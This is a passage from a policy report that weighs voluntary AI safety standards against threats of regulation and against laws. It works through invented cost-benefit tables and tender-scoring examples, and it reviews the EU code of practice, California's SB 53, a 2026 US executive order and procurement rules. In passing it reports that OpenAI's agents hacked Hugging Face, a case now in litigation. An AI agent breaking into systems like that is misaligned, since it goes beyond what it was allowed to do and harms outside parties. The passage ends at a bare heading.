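The evidence that outside audits work is weaker than their popularity suggests. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes and says his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. But later studies found no measurable benefit when Responsible Care introduced certification of management systems.

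The effect of sanctions is hard to separate from other influences because programmes with real penalties usually also have a regulator and an outside check. The British device law is the clearest case of a voluntary request becoming a legal duty with penalties, and uptake grew about twice as fast around the time it took effect. Under Responsible Care, the association could revoke a firm's membership, but it had never expelled anyone, so firms that knew this had little to fear.

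Buyers can make suppliers obtain a certificate without any new law. Ford required its suppliers to certify to ISO 14001, and the British government requires Cyber Essentials on some contracts. None of these studies shows whether suppliers that certify because a customer requires it change their practices as much as those that volunteer. US defence contracts, which have their own cyber security rules, provide evidence on what happens when buyers rely on suppliers' own statements.

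### Where the comparison with AI is weak

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law required plants to report their releases of each toxic chemical. They warned that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of those industries. For example, no law requires a firm that sells software for ranking repairs to report how often the software puts a gas leak near the bottom of the list. If a voluntary AI standard failed as Responsible Care did, its sponsors could keep calling it a success for years before anyone had the data to contradict them.

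The polluting facilities also had detailed rules to obey. Potoski and Prakash found that ISO 14001 improved compliance with existing law, but they do not claim that it would still work if that law were weaker. Many AI suppliers have few AI-specific legal duties. A management system might help the software firm meet its privacy and discrimination obligations, but if no law requires AI testing, the system cannot improve legal compliance in that area.

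Leading AI developers, like nuclear operators, are few enough for a regulator to watch each one closely. But they are more like chemical companies in that they compete hard and a scandal at one can damage the reputation of all. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by improving the industry's public image without fixing the underlying problem.

AI safety is also harder to observe than a contact address or the weight of a chemical. A small change to a model or its instructions can alter its behaviour, so last year's test results may be a poor guide to the product a customer uses today. Factory pollution changes too, but factories do not usually replace their main machinery suddenly and without telling customers.

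ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, is probably the closest precedent for ordinary AI suppliers. If AI follows the same pattern, a certified software firm may keep better records and break fewer laws, but its software may not rank repairs any better.

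## Choosing between a voluntary standard, a threat of regulation and a law

Voluntary programmes in other industries worked best where a regulator was watching, possibly because suppliers compare the cost of a safety practice with what they expect to lose by skipping it. Voluntary standards, threats of regulation and laws each change that comparison differently.

### The supplier's calculation

A supplier interested only in profit follows a safety practice when

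C < B + p × L

Here C is the cost of the practice and B is the business the supplier gains by following it. p is the chance that someone finds and punishes a failure, and L is the resulting loss, including fines, damages and customers who leave.

Suppose it would cost the firm that sells repair-ranking software $400,000 to test its releases properly. All the figures in this example are invented.

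| Invented figures | B | p | L | B + p × L | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | $50,000 | 5% | $1 million | $100,000 | No |
| Contract | $250,000 | 30% | $1 million | $550,000 | Yes |
| Statute | $50,000 | 10% | $5 million | $550,000 | Yes |

Under the voluntary standard, few customers ask about testing and hardly anyone checks whether firms do it. The contract raises B because the housing agency buys only from firms that test, and it raises p because the agency can ask for the test records. The statute brings in no extra sales, and a regulator with hundreds of firms to watch will miss most failures, but the penalty is large enough to make up for both.

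Both the contract and the statute stop working if enforcement is weak. If the agency never asks for the records and p falls to 5%, complying with the contract is worth only $300,000 to the firm, which is less than testing costs. Complying with the statute is also worth $300,000 if the regulator catches 5% of failures instead of 10%. If the legislature caps the loss at $1 million, that value is $150,000, hardly more than under the voluntary standard.

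A voluntary standard can still succeed when the practice is cheap. In this example, the firm would adopt any practice that cost less than $100,000. But the formula leaves out inattention, which is presumably one reason most makers of connected devices went years without a contact address for reporting security flaws. It also leaves out conscience. Some managers will pay for a test because they don't want a tenant to die in a gas explosion.

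### What a credible threat of law adds

A threat of law can change the calculation in two ways, and they depend on opposite beliefs about whether the law will come.

Suppliers have a reason to follow a voluntary standard if they believe that doing so will make a law less likely. Suppose 20 suppliers each expect a law to cost them $2 million, and the chance of the law would fall from 60% to 40% if all of them followed the standard. That reduction is worth 20% × $2 million, or $400,000, to each supplier. Added to the $100,000 from the voluntary case, that makes $500,000 each, so all 20 would be better off if they all paid for testing.

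However, one firm's testing lowers the chance of the law by only about one percentage point, which is worth $20,000 to that firm. Its total benefit from testing is $120,000, far below the cost, so it does better by leaving the testing to the other 19. Every firm can make the same calculation. Twenty small software firms probably wouldn't avoid this problem, but a few large developers might, because a refusal by any one of them could be enough to provoke legislators.

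Suppliers have a reason to prepare if they believe the law is coming whatever they do. Suppose a firm that tests early will save $600,000 in rushed work and early penalties once the law arrives. At a 60% chance of a law, this adds $360,000 and brings the total to $460,000, enough to justify testing now. The firm gains nothing by waiting for others, because no other firm can prepare for it. But if the chance of a law drops to 20%, the total falls to $220,000 and the firm stops testing. Australian organisations faced a change of this kind in December 2025, when their government shelved the mandatory guardrails.

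A government that wants firms to prepare should therefore publish the content of the planned law and a date for it. Hinting that good conduct might make a law unnecessary gives each firm a much weaker reason to act. It may also attract insincere promises. Short and Toffel found that American facilities kept commitments less often when they had made them under an explicit threat of sanctions.

American AI developers have had vague signals about future regulation. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) described the promises as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", so signing was not a way to avoid legislation, but the text gave no date for it. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 was vaguer. According to ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the signatories agreed only that over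 time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

The threat of regulation has probably grown since then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. A federal law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

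### The EU code of practice

The European Union has attached a voluntary code to an existing law, the AI Act. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, such as the model behind a chatbot. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological attacks and loss of human control. These duties have applied since August 2025.

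The code describes one way to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted it. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties the chapter covers. The Commission also promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which it said would mean greater predictability and less administration. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

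Signing the code mainly lowers C in the calculation. A developer has to meet the legal duties whether or not it signs, but signing means it doesn't have to invent its own method of meeting them and defend that method to a regulator.

Most leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories and Aleph Alpha and Mistral among the European ones. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign, and so had not gained the benefits of signing. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had also not signed. Companies that did not sign must still obey the AI Act if they offer models in the EU.

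Meta refused to sign the code, which suggests that the Commission was not forcing American companies to sign, as the US administration had claimed it was. Still, a code is harder to decline when a company that declines must satisfy the same regulator without it.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Office can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

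The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluation and companies' monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

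Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the office's informal talks on compliance. The duty to publish had been law for a year by then. The Act allows extra time for older models, so some of these companies may not have been late. Still, many firms seem not to have changed their behaviour in response to a binding rule that no one was actively enforcing.

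In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed as a result. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and can then impose fines or remove the model from the market. Public reports do not show that the Commission had gone beyond asking questions by late November.

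In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to use all of these powers. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored in safety tests. Without that capacity, p could stay low for the most serious failures, despite the large fines.

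The code has already become stricter in one respect. Some developers' safety frameworks let them accept more risk when a competitor has released an equally dangerous model. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office restricted such clauses to exceptional circumstances and required strict evidence at a July 2026 meeting with signatories. The office also explained that information about how people use a model can count towards the risk assessment, alongside tests before release.

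### California's SB 53 and similar state laws

California took a simpler approach in SB 53, in force since January 2026. Large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

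SB 53's cap on fines is low for a large developer. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of $10 billion and a 10% chance of being caught (both figures invented). Its expected fine for one violation would be at most $100,000 under SB 53, compared with $30 million under the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might cost it more than the fine. But the fine alone is unlikely to delay the launch of a major model.

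SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less. It punishes a company for breaking its own framework, so a framework that says "may consider" carries less legal risk than a precise one. In late February 2026, nearly two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. There is no evidence that SB 53 influenced the decision, but the law did not stop Anthropic from weakening its policy.

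There is little evidence yet on whether SB 53 has changed developers' conduct. Researchers could test this by comparing what developers wrote in their frameworks with what they did ahead of particular launches, both before and after the law took effect in January 2026. Counting published frameworks would not settle the question, because twelve companies had already published theirs by the end of 2025. Records of what developers did ahead of launches may become easier to obtain if California brings a case under the law.

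Private claimants are already citing SB 53. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a nonprofit and a law firm filed a class action in San Francisco. Duball reports that the complaint alleges a breach of California's computer fraud act. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. No court has yet decided whether SB 53 can be used this way.

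New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier safety laws. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI-related bills in 46 state legislatures as of July 2026, and no comprehensive federal law. But a bipartisan draft federal bill from around the start of June would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which also notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A developer that expects Congress or a court to remove a state law has less reason to prepare for it.

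### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the voluntary federal review of unreleased models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government also helps choose the trusted partners that get a model early.

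The administration had considered stricter oversight. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American medicines. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days with each model instead of up to 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry figures and presidential advisers lobbied against it. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could cooperate without delaying their launches.

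The order soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could launch broadly.

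A request with no formal legal force delayed GPT-5.6, a major OpenAI product, by about two weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote when it came out that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". His statement is direct evidence of what the company would otherwise have done. None of the White House or Seoul commitments has left such clear evidence of a change in a company's plans.

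#### Whether this is licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner for the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the administration's approach amounts to licensing. Conner argues that no single step does so, but that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. Conner also argues that the administration's treatment of Anthropic showed other companies what could happen to them, so OpenAI's agreement to limit its launch was voluntary in name only.

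The Center is a frequent critic of Trump, but writers with other politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto regime of involuntary approval. The journalist Timothy Lee had wondered whether the government was singling Anthropic out, and in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) he concluded from the delay to GPT-5.6 that it was not. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, later said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". It calls this jawboning, in which officials extract agreements from companies by hinting at unspecified punishments.

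The administration denies that it has created a licensing system. Under section 3(c) of the order, the framework cannot be read as authorizing mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Sacks said he and the White House had agreed that the order would apply only to models with a big jump in hacking ability, not to every new version. When officials completed the framework in August, they again stressed that it was voluntary (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

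Section 3(c) only prevents agencies from using that section of the order to create a licence. It does not stop them from using powers they already have, which section 5 expressly preserves, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic. The denial can therefore be accurate about the order without describing how the government treats developers.

The legal basis for the action against Anthropic is disputed. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. But a Harvard Law Review blog essay argues that this rule fits an AI model poorly, because officials would have to count possible access to outputs that do not exist yet. The Commerce Department could instead have tried to put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a suitable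 category.

Just Security had argued that mandatory licensing would need authority from Congress, and that courts would immediately block an attempt without it. This did not help OpenAI because it agreed to a request, so there was no mandate for a court to block. A developer with a finished model may reasonably prefer a two-week delay to a year of litigation against a government that could take its next product off the market.

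"Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened in June and early July, when a leading developer waited for the government's approval before a full launch. It is less clear whether this has become a standing system. An ordinary licensing law has published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The White House finalised its framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Conner lists basic questions that remain open, including which models it covers and who has seen it.

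The secrecy is a problem for anyone hoping to copy this approach. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leading companies met officials at the White House in early August, while smaller labs complained about the private rulebook. A company can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test, an easy one or none. OpenAI said it did not believe this sort of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

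### When a broken promise becomes deception

Laws against deception can give legal force to a promise that no AI statute covers. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their choices. The FTC has used this approach for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

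If the repair-software firm advertised that it tests every release on requests in poor English, then quietly stopped, a regulator could compare the advertisement with the test logs, and the difference would matter to a housing agency. If the firm had written only that it "takes fairness seriously", the regulator would have no specific claim to disprove. Like SB 53, deception law therefore gives firms a reason to be vague.

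The same applies to the September accord. If a developer told customers it had an independent auditor when it had none, that would be a false statement of fact, the simplest kind of case. Deception would be much harder to prove from the companies' stated belief that everyone should have an auditor. Statements to investors or governments raise separate problems, because consumer law is concerned with customers.

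An FTC inquiry that began in the summer of 2026 may test how far this law reaches. The Cato Institute's article mentions reports that the agency was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending legal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios then reported that it also wanted testimony from executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

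The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking a safety promise, and it may rely on its separate power over unfair practices or bring no case. Even a successful case might not produce an immediate fine, because for a first offence under section 5 the FTC usually obtains an order, and the company risks heavy penalties if it then breaks that order. The order would still turn a promise the company could once delete from its website into a legal duty.

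The Cato article objects that the FTC also intends to treat ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice, which could let officials punish a company for what its model says about politics. A narrower promise reduces this danger, because a dispute over whether a company ran a test gives officials less room to judge opinions.

### Speed, revision and learning

Supporters of voluntary rules usually argue first that they can be adopted faster than laws. The September accord took effect on the day six companies met Trump, while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had made the House's earlier principles for AI legislation obsolete. Even some legislators who have passed AI laws see a need for faster agreements. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) urged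 developers to negotiate a pact to slow frontier AI development, with independent verification, because the technology was likely to move faster than government. They added that the pact would not replace action by states, Congress or other countries.

But a company that quickly signs up to a voluntary standard can still be slow to change its behaviour. Voluntary schemes are not always quick to produce, either. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes months of infighting within the administration before the June order. Governments can also move fast with existing laws, as the Commerce Department did when it pulled two models from the market ten days after the order appeared. However, it acted without clear rules, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". A law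 that sets out emergency powers in advance could be equally fast and less arbitrary.

Voluntary rules are also easier to revise. If researchers discover that a popular safety test misses a dangerous ability, a developer can change its policy the same week, whereas a legislature that had written the test into law might take years. But a company can use the same freedom to drop a costly promise. The EU deals with this fairly well by keeping the duty in the AI Act and the methods in the code. Legislatures also revise laws, sometimes to delay them. Amendments to the AI Act postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, after some firms had presumably started to prepare.

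The case for letting developers learn under a voluntary standard is strongest for problems that nobody has solved. Stelling and colleagues found that even the best current practices in risk analysis were weak. A law requiring one method today could lock in a poor one, while developers that try different methods may find something better. Liu adds that companies that help write a rule are more likely to work with it than fight it.

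However, firms can only learn from each other's failures if they hear about them. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for US law and policy at the legal research institute LawAI, says companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants a legal duty to report incidents, with government powers to investigate the serious ones. OpenAI's three-month delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach supports this view. A reporting duty would keep nearly all the flexibility of voluntary rules, because developers could still choose their own methods.

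### Non-signatories, competition and verification

A law covers companies that would never sign a voluntary standard. This matters most when one careless supplier can do great harm, because the good conduct of the others does not protect the public from it. Meta and the big Chinese developers have not signed the EU code, but the AI Act still covers the models they offer in Europe.

The usual reply is that a country's law doesn't apply beyond its borders. An American rule would not bind a Chinese developer selling in Brazil, and RANE warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. The size of this risk depends on the rule. A duty to publish a framework costs a large developer little and would hardly affect its ability to compete, while a power to hold back a finished model could cost it months of sales.

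Within one country, a law can remove the advantage of skimping on safety, which is why several heads of leading American developers have said they would accept regulation. But a law can still favour large companies, because the fixed costs of compliance take up a larger share of a small firm's budget than of Google's. A large company that lobbies for regulation may know this. Legislators can limit the problem by exempting smaller developers, as California largely did, though an exempt company could still build something dangerous.

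The third argument for a law is that it can require proof. Outsiders reading a voluntary framework have to trust the developer's account, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand documents and test the model. How well that power works depends on the staff who use it, and the signatories of the open letter plainly doubted that the EU had enough of them. A private agreement could also require verification, as Bores and colleagues proposed, but a company that disliked the findings could leave the agreement.

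The James Madison Institute argues that if a developer cannot earn money until the White House approves its model, an administration can extract concessions from it, and that these may eventually concern speech more than safety. The Cato article makes a similar complaint about the present arrangement, under which the government need not publish its reasons or offer an appeal.

These are serious objections to giving officials wide discretion, but US officials already have it without a licensing law. Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. How the statute is drafted matters more here than the choice between voluntary and mandatory, because a good statute would limit the government as well as developers, while a bad one could make today's informal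 pressure permanent.

### Conditions that favour each choice

A voluntary standard makes sense when the practice is cheap, customers can see who follows it, and a failure would harm mainly the supplier or a buyer able to protect itself. It also suits questions on which experts still disagree, such as how to measure whether a model is likely to deceive its users. In that case the government should record current practice before publishing the standard and set a date for checking whether anything has changed.

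A threat of regulation is worth adding when legislators know roughly what they want but need time to draft the law. They should have the votes to carry out the threat, publish the likely duties early and make clear that the law will come even if some firms behave well. A government that is not ready to legislate should not make the threat, because firms that prepared for a law that never came will be slower to prepare for the next one.

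Law is the better choice when the practice is expensive, the harm falls on people who never chose the supplier, and one firm's failure could be catastrophic. All three conditions hold for severe risks from frontier models. The penalty has to be large compared with what the company saves by breaking the rule, and the regulator needs access to the company's records and needs staff who can understand them. Where the right testing methods are still uncertain, the statute can require companies to manage risk and report incidents, and leave the methods to a code that experts revise.

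None of these choices helps the housing agency much this year. Frontier safety laws cover the company that trained the underlying model, not the firm that built the repair software, and the software firm loses little by ignoring a voluntary standard. But the agency controls much of the calculation. It can raise B by refusing to buy from firms that do not test, and raise p by writing a right to inspect the test records into the contract and using that right.

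## Putting a standard into a government tender

A public buyer has the most influence over a supplier before signing a contract, while other firms are still competing for the work. Public bodies usually choose between those firms through a tender, in which the buyer publishes its requirements and suppliers submit bids. A voluntary standard can change who wins only if bidders lose marks or are disqualified for ignoring it.

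### From a use to a requirement

The buyer first needs to know whether it is buying AI. *Navigating AI procurement*, an Australian state government guide from Buying for Victoria, warns that suppliers may add AI to a product after signing the contract, or use it to deliver a service without the buyer's knowledge.

Next, the buyer describes what the AI will do and what could go wrong. The housing agency wants software to rank repair requests. The worst likely error is ranking a gas leak near the bottom, perhaps because the tenant wrote "bad smell in kitchen". Repair staff know what such requests look like, so they should help write the tender. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) advises public buyers to involve end users alongside technical, legal and procurement experts.

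The buyer then picks the practices in the standard that would prevent those errors. A tender that asks only for "alignment with the NIST framework" lets each bidder decide what that means. The agency could instead ask for tests before each release, monitoring afterwards and a way for staff to overrule the ranking. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, suggest turning each principle into a requirement and then into a clause. For example, a principle of human control could become a clause requiring that staff can override any AI recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. They have not yet tested the method on real tenders.

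Finally, the agency decides what evidence to accept. It could ask for the firm's latest test log, the error rate on urgent requests, and an example of a release that the firm delayed because of a test result. It could also test the software itself by collecting 300 old repair requests, having experienced staff mark the urgent ones, and running every bidder's software on requests the bidders haven't seen. The results would be comparable, and a small firm with good software could do well even if it writes poor bids.

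### Entry condition, scored criterion or disclosure question

A **condition of entry** excludes any bidder that fails it, however low its price, and gives no advantage to a bidder that exceeds it. It suits a practice that the buyer considers essential and can easily check. It also reduces competition. If bidders must pay for a certificate or an outside audit, small suppliers suffer most because they have fewer sales to spread the cost over. The buyer can reduce this effect by accepting equivalent evidence or by giving the winner until the launch date to obtain the certificate.

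A **scored criterion** lets more firms compete and gives safer ones more marks. However, a bidder can offset poor safety with a low price, and evaluators must be able to recognise a poor answer even when it is written confidently.

A **disclosure question** asks suppliers for information but does not score the answer. The UK Government's *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement note for central government departments and their agencies, takes this approach to suppliers' use of AI. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Improving transparency of AI use in public procurement* explains that the note advises against scoring its example questions, because suppliers are free to use AI and buyers should not penalise them for it. Buyers can add scored questions that are relevant to the contract. A disclosure question excludes no supplier and may reveal AI use that the buyer had not expected, but it gives suppliers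 little reason to change their practices because a bad answer does not lower their score.

Disclosure can put small suppliers off. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing*, interviewed American suppliers who feared that competitors would use public records laws to obtain whatever they told a government. Smaller firms were especially worried because they had few lawyers to advise them. Buyers should tell bidders in advance which answers can stay confidential.

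A tender can combine mandatory requirements, scored criteria and questions asked only for information. The housing agency could reject bids that lack a test log, score each product on the 300 hidden requests, and ask which company trained the underlying model without scoring the answer.

### How a weaker bid wins

Suppose two firms bid for the repair-ranking contract, one at $800,000 and the other at $1 million. All the figures in this example are invented. The agency gives the lowest price 100 points and higher prices proportionally fewer, so the $1 million bid gets 80 points.

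| | Weight | Cheaper bid ($800,000) | Safer bid ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50% | 100 | 80 |
| Features and service | 40% | 80 | 80 |
| Safety | 10% | 30 | 90 |
| **Weighted total** | | **85** | **81** |

The cheaper bid wins even though its safety score is a third of its rival's. Its 20-point lead on price adds 10 points to its total, while the safer bid's 60-point lead on safety adds only 6.

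The agency could move some weight from price to safety and leave features and service at 40%. If safety has a weight of w, price has 60% − w, and the safer bid wins when

60 × w > 20 × (60% − w)

The safer bid wins when w is above 15%. At 15% the bids tie, and at 20% the safer bid wins by 82 to 78.

But the other firm can respond with a lower price. If it bid $600,000, the safer bid's price score would drop to 60, and the cheaper bid would win by 78 to 74 even with safety weighted at 20%. The agency can prevent this by setting a minimum safety score. If it rejects every bid that scores below 50 on safety, the cheaper bid loses at any price, and the safety weight can stay at 10%. The agency then pays $200,000 more than the original cheaper bid, so it should check that the score of 30 reflects weak software and not a badly written answer.

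Both solutions depend on evaluators who can tell the bids apart. If they were unsure how to judge the answers and gave the two firms 60 and 70 for safety, both bids would pass the minimum, and the safer bid would win at the original prices only if safety counted for more than 40% of the score. The agency should test its scoring on invented bids like these before it publishes the tender, because buyers generally cannot change the weights once the real bids arrive.

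### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Some bidders will offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of safety. *Procuring AI*, a law firm's guide (Teys, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), advises buyers to verify such certificates. A genuine certificate from an independent auditor shows that the firm's AI management system met the standard's requirements when the auditor examined it. This is useful because a firm without such a system may not notice when an update makes its product worse.

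The certificate does not show how a particular model behaves. The software firm could identify the risk of misclassifying reports of gas leaks, judge it acceptable, record the decision properly and pass its audit. The agency would still not know the product's error rate, or whether the firm had tested it on requests like those the agency's tenants write. The certificate also does not cover how the company that supplied the underlying model manages its work. That company would need its own certificate.

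Kuehnert and colleagues found that American agencies often treat ISO certificates as a rough guide to a supplier's basic practices. The researchers point out that no comparable certification exists for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular job.

A buyer can learn more from the documents behind the certificate:

- The **scope** shows which parts of the business the auditor covered. The team that builds the product should be among them.
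- The **statement of applicability** lists the controls the firm uses and its reasons for leaving others out.
- The **risk and impact assessments** for the product on offer show whether the firm has considered the errors that worry the buyer.

The certificate deserves marks under a heading such as "management of AI risk", but not under product safety, where those marks could hide a poor test result. Evidence from the chemical industry also suggests caution, since researchers found no measurable fall in emissions when its Responsible Care programme made members certify their management systems.

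### What current rules require of agencies

#### The United States

Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), by Russell Vought, director of the White House's budget office, tells federal agencies how to buy AI. It applies to contracts from tenders issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date. The US Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 2026 letter to procurement staff, still lists the memorandum as a reference.

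The memorandum is mandatory for most federal agencies, but it qualifies many of its duties. Agencies must work out early whether a system is likely to have a high-impact use and must test the systems that bidders propose, both "to the greatest extent practicable". High-impact uses include those where the AI's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's access to housing, or their life and well-being. A federal agency buying the repair-ranking software would probably have to treat it as high-impact. It would then have to say so in the tender, when practicable, and tell bidders what documentation it would require.

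The memorandum's strongest rules are on testing. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data it has defined, and the supplier should not be able to see that data. The memorandum only recommends other measures, such as detailed demonstrations before the tender.

The memorandum excludes several kinds of purchase, including common commercial products in which AI plays a minor part, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, and AI for national security systems. It also does not govern AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work, although agencies must consider whether to make contractors disclose that use.

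M-25-22 does not make any voluntary standard a condition of bidding or set a minimum weight for safety. An agency could follow it fully, test every product and still award the contract to the lowest bidder.

#### Australia

Australia's disclosure rule covers AI that suppliers use in their own work. The Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reported that the government would require all suppliers under whole-of-government arrangements (purchasing deals that cover many agencies) to disclose any plans to use AI. But the plan's list of deliverables, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, applies the requirement to only two panels of approved suppliers: the Management Advisory Services Panel, for consultants, and the People Panel, for recruitment and labour hire.

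An agency that asks these suppliers for a quote now chooses whether to consent to the use of AI. If it consents, the supplier has to explain which systems it will use, how and how much it will use them, and how it handles data and governs their use, according to a notice from the Australian Department of Finance. If the agency does not consent, the supplier must not use AI for the work. The department's user guide for the consultancy panel, *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government* (2026), reminds agencies that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive.

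Most central government bodies must use the consultancy panel, though they can spend a limited amount on consultants outside it. The guide says agencies "should" use its template for quotes and, where the agency allows AI, suppliers "must" describe how they plan to use it. The disclosure rule will affect many small firms, because agencies can generally approach only small and medium-sized suppliers for jobs worth less than A$125,000. The law firm Lander & Rogers expects the extra reporting to take up agencies' and suppliers' time, and says it may affect the cost of services.

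The consultancy panel excludes services unique to information technology, so this rule would not help an Australian agency buy repair-ranking software. For such purchases, the Digital Transformation Agency published guidance and a checklist in December 2025. Agencies can choose how far to follow this advice, but a separate government policy requires them to carry out impact assessments for their own uses of AI.

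#### California

California is considering whether to vet suppliers themselves as well as their products. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 in March 2026. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) describes a process in which companies would explain their safeguards against illegal content, biased models and violations of civil rights and free speech.

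The order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certifications that "may" become part of state contracting, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). The order itself did not require state agencies to demand anything from bidders. The certifications would be self-attestations, in which suppliers vouch for their own policies.

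### How public bodies buy AI in practice

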